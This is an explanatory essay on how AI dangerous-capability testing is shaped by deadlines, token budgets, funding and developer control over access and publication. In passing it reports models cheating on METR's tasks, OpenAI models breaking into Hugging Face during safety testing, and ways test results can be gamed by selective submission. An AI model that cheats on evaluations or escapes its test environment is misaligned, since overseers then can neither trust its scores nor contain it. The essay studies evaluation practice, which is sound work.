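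Fixing the hours in advance simplifies the arithmetic, but the result holds without it. Suppose the tester can stop as soon as she finds something. If she finds nothing, she'll keep testing until her estimate of the danger falls to *c*/(λ*V*). When *V* is $100,000, that threshold is 2.5%, and she reaches it after about 141 hours. When *V* is $20,000, it is 12.5%, and she reaches it after about 55 hours.

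### Motives the example leaves out

The tester in the example cares only about money and her own time, but many real testers take pride in their work or worry about what the model could do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that organisers tried to motivate human participants with anything from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to help AI safety. Those appeals would be pointless if every tester cared only about money and time.

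Pride may set a minimum on how long a tester searches. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and need incentives only to go further. If the tester would happily put in a 40-hour week for nothing extra, she will search even when she otherwise wouldn't have. That gives her a 55% chance of finding the capability and lowers the risk after a null result from 30% to 16%. Her pride makes little difference when *V* is $20,000, since she would have worked 44 hours anyway. Concern for safety instead makes a finding more valuable to her. If avoiding the harm matters as much to her as $80,000, she'll search for 124 hours even when the money alone would justify only 44.

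A reputation for thoroughness could have the same effect, provided clients want thoroughness and can recognise it. These motives may well be stronger than the financial ones among people who chose to work on AI safety, but the model can't show whether they are. The experiments on auditors covered later are better evidence of how people respond when their pay changes.

A tester also need not be as calculating as the one in the example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess can develop a conscious or unconscious bias towards the client. A tester might sincerely believe that 44 hours was enough. The example also assumes that the tester reports whatever she finds, but she might find something and play it down.

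### Bounties and penalties for misses

In the worked example, a bigger bounty always leads to more searching. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) reached a different conclusion by letting the companies under inspection react. In its model, a government licenses private inspectors to check whether AI companies are developing their systems safely. Inspectors who pay an extra cost of 1 can catch unsafe companies, with a 60% success rate in the main scenario, while those who don't pay catch none. Companies see which kind of inspector they face before they decide how to behave, and both sides gradually copy whoever is doing best.

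A flat payment gives inspectors no reason to become good, because good and bad inspectors both receive it. A bounty for each unsafe company caught fails too. Companies behave safely when the inspector is good, so she catches nobody and earns no bounty to cover the cost of her training. Inspectors then stop investing in training, and companies become unsafe again. The scheme that worked best paid every inspector but took the money back if an unsafe company got past them. The payment only had to exceed the extra cost of being good, and Bova and colleagues set it at 1.2, but some inspectors still chose to stay bad.

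The objection to bounties is weaker for capability tests. A company can change its behaviour when a good inspector arrives, but a trained model doesn't lose an ability because its tester is skilled. A developer could respond by removing dangerous material from its next model's training data, which would leave less to find but also make the model safer.

Penalties for misses should help in both settings. In the worked example, if a miss comes to light with probability *q* and then costs the tester *P*, her incentive to search rises from *V* to *V* + *qP*. A 10% chance of losing $800,000 would bring a tester with *V* = $20,000 up to 124 hours of searching. But somebody has to discover the misses. Bova and colleagues' scheme depends on a government that can do so. If a tester expects never to be found out, *q* = 0 and the penalty adds nothing to her incentive.

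### What weak tests do to a threshold

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, the same three researchers later modelled what happens to a capability threshold when tests are weak (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024). They placed all danger on a single scale and ordered the tests along it. Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, the rate at which tests there detect a danger that is present. A model's estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects. They assumed no false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

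If a model's true danger *y* lies above a threshold *y*\*, the chance that every test misses the crossing is e^(−*R*), where *R* is the total sensitivity of the tests between *y*\* and *y*. This is the formula from the worked example, with *R* in place of λ*h*. Tests below the threshold don't help detect the crossing, however good they are.

Their illustration measures danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and danger rises by one unit per step of AI progress. It compares two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When both sets cover the whole scale evenly, the sensitive tests detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps and the weaker ones after 1.5. The weaker tests miss it altogether just under 10% of the time, which is better than one might expect, because they have many chances to detect it as the model becomes more dangerous.

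If testers run short of resources and sensitivity collapses above level 6, the sensitive tests still miss the crossing only about 10% of the time, but the weaker ones now miss it about 40% of the time. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity collapses, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time, so good tests of moderate danger give almost no protection against missing severe danger.

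Bova and colleagues list several reasons why sensitivity might fall in practice. One is competition, because a developer racing to release first has less time for tests. When they simulate this, early investment makes the estimates more accurate for a while, then a large error appears just past the threshold. Sensitivity might also fall because of motivated reasoning, in which staff dismiss early warnings as false positives and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, especially under a tight deadline.

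These results show the consequences of low effort, not how common it is. The researchers set the sensitivities themselves, so nobody in the model decides how hard to search. They say their numbers are purely illustrative, that the model's strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and that the sensitivity of a real test is hard to work out. A single scale of danger is also a big simplification, since an AI system can be far better at hacking than at biology.

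### A simulated evaluator that sells to developers

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen if an evaluator came to depend on developers for its income. Six imaginary developers compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds while an evaluator publishes their benchmark scores. Language models make the strategic decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

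To represent a captured evaluator, the evaluator was turned into a company and four things were changed. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and keep the best score. Those who paid also learned early how new benchmarks would be scored. Some developers had extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions, and the evaluator kept the fees. Meta did something similar to repeated submission before releasing Llama 4, when it privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Even if ten versions are equally good, the best of their noisy scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

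In the two pairs of runs with language models, capture widened the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction by 0.011 and 0.008. These are small changes on a scale where most of the developers' abilities started between 0.25 and 0.55. Market concentration under capture fell in the language-model runs but rose in 30 rule-based runs, and neither change was firmly established. Dave and colleagues had also removed the usual delay in reporting scores to show the mechanism at its most extreme.

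The simulation is weak evidence about dangerous-capability tests for other reasons too. It covers public leaderboards, where developers want high scores, and leaves out the internal tests they use for release decisions. The captured evaluator sells attempts and information, but it never chooses to search less carefully.

A developer hoping for reassurance from a danger test would want the lowest score, so the equivalent abuse would be to commission several searches and publish the one that found least. In the worked example, a single 44-hour search has a 42% chance of missing a capability that is present. With three independent searches of that length, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one found nothing, which the developer could then publish.

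## Do short deadlines and small budgets hide capabilities?

The tester in the worked example chose for herself when to stop. Many real testers have to stop because the developer wants to launch.

In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported testers' concerns that OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testers had recently had just days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days for the much stronger o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless".

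Testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work, Windows Central reported, citing a person familiar with the testing. A team that had stopped after a week in 2023 would apparently have missed them and reported that the model was safer than it was. Testers in 2025 knew better where to look, so they might have found the same capabilities sooner.

OpenAI defended its methods but, in these accounts, did not deny that the testing windows had shrunk. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests accounted for much of the time saved. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI ran its most demanding misuse tests, which involve training the model further, only on older and weaker models. OpenAI replied that no standard required such training, and that it followed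 best practice and documented what it did. Later that month, it concluded that o3 fell below the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

By July 2026, the complaint had spread beyond one company. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they were getting days for testing instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, and they hit their individual usage caps before they could run a large test. Computing costs were also rising. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arose because developers grant access voluntarily.

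Most of this evidence comes from people who would like more time and money, many of them anonymous. METR's reports are more specific. In November 2025 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks and published a log. It received an early version on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. On November 12 OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

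Developers aren't always the ones who limit testing time. In 2025, METR spent only about one workday per model on elicitation when it tested a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, even though anyone could download the weights. METR said this was less than it had spent on some earlier models and that the models might perform much better with a different scaffold.

### How a short window lowers a score

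Suppose a tester has a week with a new model and wants to know how well it can hack.

She begins by improving the scaffold. She runs the model, works out why it failed, changes something and runs it again. If each round takes two days, she gets three rounds. Palisade Research's gains on InterCode-CTF came from many small fixes, so three rounds might have captured only some of them. METR had a similar problem with OpenAI's first o1 models in 2024. After about ten days, it couldn't confidently put an upper bound on the models' capabilities, because small changes to the scaffold were still producing large gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

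Then the tester has to fit in enough attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 71 short hacking tasks, which it runs five times each with up to 50 million tokens per run. (Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.) If every run used its full allowance, the set would take 17.75 billion tokens. At a hypothetical rate limit of one million tokens a minute, that would mean more than 12 days of continuous running. If she shared the connection equally with one other tester, she would have to cut each run to about 14 million tokens to finish the set in a week.

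More connections would let her run tasks side by side, but they wouldn't shorten a single long run. If she found a fault in the scaffold at hour 28 of a run like Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser, she would have to start again.

A tester on a short deadline may not have time to read the transcripts, and METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how much reading them can matter. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR's staff read failed runs, they identified seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Leaving these out raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Reading can also lower a score. Staff found 14 runs in which the model had cheated, and counting those as failures had already cut the estimate by about an hour. Neither correction would have changed METR's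 conclusion that the model posed little risk, but errors of this size could change the conclusion for a model closer to a risk threshold.

Finally, the version a tester examines may not be the one that people use. Testers who start before the model is finished get a snapshot, called a checkpoint, and the developer keeps training after that. OpenAI said in 2025 that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the released models, but that isn't true of every model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint. The newer one completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. The earlier result was accurate for the checkpoint tested, but it was out of date within weeks.

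### What a smaller budget would have missed

AISI has the best measurements of how scores depend on budget. Its researchers give a model a large token budget, record how many tokens it has used when it solves each task, and plot the share of tasks solved against tokens used. The curve shows the score a tester would have recorded with any smaller budget.

One of AISI's tests is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have reported that no model could take over the network. With up to 100 million tokens, the newer Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5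 in 3 of 10.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released up to February 2026 and found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance had not levelled off at the higher limit. The improvement required no special skill from the person running the model, so an attacker could get it by paying for a longer run.

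The shorter hacking tasks show the same pattern. In a study with Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, or

*S*(*T*) = *a* + *b* log₂ *T*,

where *S* is the success rate, *T* is the number of tokens and *b* is the gain per doubling.

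AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each adds about 5.4 percentage points. The model would then cross a hypothetical developer threshold of 20% at about 14 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would record 17.5% and report the model as below the threshold.

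Low token limits affect long tasks most. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens needed rose roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. If a tester sets the same limit for every task, models therefore have enough tokens for the short tasks but run out on the long ones, which are often the most worrying. For the strongest models in AISI's study, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task they could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

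The 14-hour figure is shaky because it probably extrapolates beyond the tasks. In May 2026 the longest task in that suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI deliberately set the 2.5 million limit to compare models over time, which is sensible, but it says openly that the limit understates what models can do, so results under that limit are a poor basis for ruling out a danger.

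### Where more tokens don't help

Larger budgets help much less on some tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' scores on five tests that don't involve hacking, using both the budgets typical of published tests and much larger ones.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
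| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software tests gained little partly because testers already run them with generous budgets. On HealthBench, by contrast, models had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit but not when judging whether a patient would have recovered. A model planning a biology experiment also gets little feedback unless someone does the experiment, so the hacking curves may be of little use for estimating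 how much a short biology test misses.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam partly depend on feedback that a real user might not have. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. The average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. This kind of feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether the break-in worked.

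Older models also benefit less from a large token budget. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever allowed, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. So the deadline may have kept METR from doing some scaffold work, but its token limit probably didn't hide much capability. AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a limit that was high enough last year may be too low now.

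*OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, points out that the model's score on ExploitBench was still climbing at the largest budget in OpenAI's chart, where it was just below the score of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The commentary raises the possibility that OpenAI stopped there on purpose, but doesn't claim to know. Whatever the motive, the rising curve is reason enough to doubt that the score is the model's maximum. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has argued for publishing performance against computing power. The abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, also proposes that companies' safety frameworks account for realistic use at high budgets.

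The short hacking tasks cost fairly little to run. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. At the average price, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. But a billion-token run at the same price per token would cost at least $200, and a tester needs many runs. New tests can cost far more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

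### Can testers make up for lost time?

OpenAI's main reply in 2025 was automation, which does save work. METR had a model screen 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating, which left its staff only 27 to read. The same monitor had caught 95% of the known cases in earlier examples. People still had to judge each flagged case, and they rejected 13 of the 27. Automation can also repeat a mistake quickly. Meta's original memory tests were fully automatic, and running them more times with the same prompt would still have missed most of what Project Zero found.

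Testers can also start while the model is still in training. METR did some of its work this way, using an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to look for faulty tasks before the final version arrived. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks testing has to start earlier also because a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing. But an early start helps with a late deadline only if testers can repeat the important runs on the final model. The newer Mythos checkpoint shows why they need to, and the bug that OpenAI reported on November 12 shows how easily they can lose the time to do so.

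The third reply is that testers already know what earlier models could do. METR relied on this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose result fitted the trend from previous models. OpenAI also assured METR that it knew of no evidence against the findings and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR accepted those assurances without checking them. Relying on earlier models is reasonable when the new model is a small step from the last, but METR warned that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better at hacking than expected from AISI's trend.

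A trend in past scores can also contain the same underestimate that testers are using it to detect. AISI's estimate of progress over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If testers give every model the same small budget, each new score may fit the trend while falling further below the model's real ability.

More access doesn't always produce a usable measurement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model and its unedited reasoning, but the model cheated so often that its measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust, so it used OpenAI's other scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was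 below the Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR attributed the problem to the cheating, not a lack of time, and a longer test with the same tasks might have had the same problem.

### What to test first

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises published advice from France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) for testers short of time, computing power, access or expertise. INESIA recommends that they first establish what decision the test will inform and which results would change it. They should then run light tests to see whether anything is worth pursuing, and state the limitations in their report.

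This is good advice when the light test finds something, but it is risky to stop when it finds nothing. A light test of The Last Ones would have found no model that could complete the attack, and the heavier test would never have happened. When deciding whether to release a model, it seems better to use a large budget on a few of the hardest tasks and check whether performance is still rising as the budget grows. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in this way, and to predict the results of long runs from short ones.

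Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success gives an attacker the best value, but it doesn't show what an attacker with plenty of money could achieve. Cost per success also can't be calculated when no attempt succeeds, which is when a tester most needs to know whether to continue.

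### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The time available also depends on how a developer organises its own testers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, soon after the attack on Hugging Face. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and hacking.

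OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper didn't withdraw its report. Both agree that different people now lead different areas, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists.

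CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". It also cites an unnamed source who described anxiety among staff that the company wasn't focused enough.

Neither account says whether testers gained or lost hours. Closer contact with the people training a model could let testers start sooner and learn about better scaffolds. It could also make it harder for them to ask for a delay, particularly if no separate team is responsible for the overall result. Even after the reorganisation, OpenAI delayed Astra that August, when early results were alarming. A delay would be less likely for a model with reassuring early results, because nobody would have an obvious reason to ask for more time.

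## Does it matter who pays the tester and who grants access?

Testers depend on the developer for access to a model before its release, for a version that doesn't refuse requests, and for more time before a launch if they need it. Developers therefore have some influence even over testers they don't pay. They have more over testers who rely on them for wages or fees, or who need their permission to publish.

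| Tester | Who pays | Who can end the access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Paid contractor | The developer, in money or credits | The developer | The developer, by written approval |
| Donor-funded evaluator | Donors, though developers often supply the computing | The developer | Varies from written approval by the developer to removal of confidential details |
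| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer, where testing is voluntary | The institute, within any confidentiality terms it has accepted |

### Staff and paid contractors

A developer's own staff usually know the most about a model, but the company can fire them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, citing a "breach of trust", while the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. These reports don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for an unwelcome test result, but colleagues deciding how hard to push for a delay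 probably noticed the dismissals.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the most detailed public terms for outside testers. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment or credits towards the cost of running its models, and some decline it. No payment depends on the results.

That rule removes the most direct incentive to report a null result. But it also rules out a bounty for finding a dangerous capability, and testers may still worry about whether they'll be hired again.

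OpenAI's control over publication is tighter. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which it says is to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. One contract excerpt that OpenAI has published lets a tester publish research if the use isn't commercial, the research reveals nothing confidential and OpenAI approves in writing beforehand. The clause lists no grounds on which OpenAI may refuse.

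Under the same excerpt, a model's outputs are confidential if OpenAI hasn't released that version by the proposed publication date. A tester who found a dangerous ability in an early checkpoint would therefore need OpenAI's permission to reveal it, even if OpenAI had since released a later checkpoint. A second, looser excerpt exempts noncommercial research on publicly available models from confidentiality, and most of its other restrictions end after two years.

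OpenAI has approved detailed reports under these arrangements, including METR's on GPT-5 and one on o1 by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Outsiders can't tell how many reports it has rejected, or how many testers softened a draft because they expected OpenAI to object.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that by September 2026 OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify if the finding is that a model shouldn't be released, because the public might learn of it only after the launch.

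### Dependence without payment

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing the companies' money. It runs on donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

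METR accepts a significant quantity of free tokens from AI companies, but it probably depends on the companies more for access to unreleased models and to models' unedited reasoning. With enough donations, it could buy tokens for any public model, but it can get this other access only if the developer agrees.

When METR's team tested GPT-4 in 2023, as part of the Alignment Research Center, its limited access to the model caused two problems that more donations would not have solved. According to an account quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the team never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which was better in ways relevant to the test. The team would also have needed to train the model further to reach a reliable judgement.

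Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side". METR itself acknowledged in its 2026 Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report's design and judgement calls. This is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion, since METR had little to gain by admitting it, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

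Good relations with AI developers matter more for some kinds of evaluation than for others. METR (2025) planned to assess the risk from each company in partnership with that company, partly using information it requested, and then to combine the results into an industry-wide assessment. That assessment would have a large gap if even one leading developer declined to take part. An evaluator who tests only public models doesn't depend on developers agreeing to participate.

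In the worked example, fear of losing access acts like a pay cut. Suppose a finding is again worth $120,000 to an evaluator, this time in reputation and future donations, and access to a developer's models is worth $1 million. If an unwelcome finding carries a 2% chance of losing that access, the expected cost is $20,000, and the evaluator does best to search for 124 hours. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $100,000, and the best search length falls to 44 hours. The developer pays the evaluator nothing in either case, and it doesn't have to make a threat as long as the evaluator believes the risk exists.

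Real evaluators might instead search just as hard and play down what they found. Readers would have trouble telling the two responses apart, and secrecy makes it harder. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information about models, its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know the evaluation timeline and which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. There are good security reasons for this, but if a developer pulled out at that stage, the public might never learn that a test had begun.

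A published review can rest on evidence that readers can't see. In 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions that its assessment would rely on, but was unable to publish Anthropic's answers.

### A critic that kept its access

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, the danger of its models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One of METR's objections was that a survey about how people used the model had too few respondents, and questions that were too coarse, to give much evidence about the overall risk. METR (2026) released its original and updated reviews in May, explained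 how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise its report.

Anthropic continued to give METR access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, and NPR described concern in the field about what the report implied.

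So a developer may tolerate a lot of criticism. But this example involves only one company and one evaluator, and METR is so well known that dropping it would have attracted attention. A small testing firm can't count on the same protection. A developer also loses less when a reviewer finds a weak argument in its report than when a tester finds a capability that stops a launch.

### Evaluators inside the company

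Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into their companies with employee-like access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

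OpenAI's version began on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ by assessor.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review its tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Requiring approval is a reasonable precaution, but it also gives OpenAI a veto over who investigates it.

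Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

The publication terms are also better than those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. Transluce has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a four-month project by a team of six, calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal.

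Some restrictions remain. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its most capable ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them, but the public won't. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

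OpenAI also restricts conversations with its employees. NPR reported that if an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews with employees were important because they show outsiders what they have missed. A capability tester, for example, could learn of a scaffold that works better than the one she built. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

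Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

These pilots cover how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. They don't primarily test for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, so a capability tester working for OpenAI may not get the same rights. If she did, a null result would be easier to interpret, because her report could list the tools and model versions she requested but didn't receive.

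### Government institutes

The staff of the UK AI Security Institute have a kind of security that contractors lack, because a developer can't cut a government institute's budget or decline to renew its contract. They still need developers' cooperation to do their best work. In one set of hacking tests that OpenAI described, the institute switched off the classifiers that normally restrict such requests, to measure what the models could do without them. It could hardly have done this to a model on OpenAI's servers without the company's help.

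Access in the United States also relies on goodwill, because the White House's framework for testing AI is voluntary (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Unlike charities, governments can threaten to legislate if companies stop cooperating. This probably improves a government institute's bargaining position, though a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may hesitate to make that threat.

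METR also receives public money, since the UK institute is one of its supporters and the European AI Office pays it for technical help. Donor-funded and government-funded testing therefore overlap more than the table suggests.

### How often reports disclose these ties

Reports rarely describe an evaluator's dependence, so readers usually can't allow for it. Only three of the 20 reports in the *Audit Cards* study by Staufer and colleagues gave any details about conflicts of interest, contracts or the choice of auditors. Those three mostly described the people hired to set a human standard for comparison and included little about the main testing team.

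The study graded each report from 0 to 2 on several kinds of context. This kind had the lowest average, 0.15. Only three reports scored above zero, all from developers (Cohere's paper on its Aya model and two of Google's papers on Gemini). All the reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute scored zero, although these are the organisations whose independence matters most to readers.

An unbiased tester's report could still score zero in this study, because Staufer and colleagues graded only what each report said. A reader could have found METR's funding on its website, for example. But a general statement about funding doesn't show who approved a particular report, or whether the developer refused a request for better access. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that the study examined, only eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two called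 for details of the testers' access and resources.

The sample ends in early 2025, and the terms that Transluce and Apollo have published since then are much more informative. The experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed identified an obstacle that disclosure can't remove, which is that developers grant access voluntarily and can therefore refuse to work with an evaluator who insists on describing the terms.

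### Do evaluators gain from alarming results?

Some critics worry instead that evaluators are too close to people who believe AI is dangerous, and so have reason to exaggerate the danger.

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* develops this argument most fully. He points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, which would give the evaluators more work. Leicht thinks opponents of regulation will find this connection easy to attack. He gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft California's AI safety bill SB 1047 while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht argues that it reduced political support for the bill.

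News coverage gives evaluators another incentive. Frightening new abilities make the news, and a model that misbehaves in 1% of cases makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%. Leicht expects this to pull evaluators towards dramatic tests of what a model can do and away from careful work on how often it does it. Donors could add to this pull, since people who give to METR because they fear losing control of AI might be less impressed by a run of reassuring results. METR's list of funders doesn't show whether any of them react that way.

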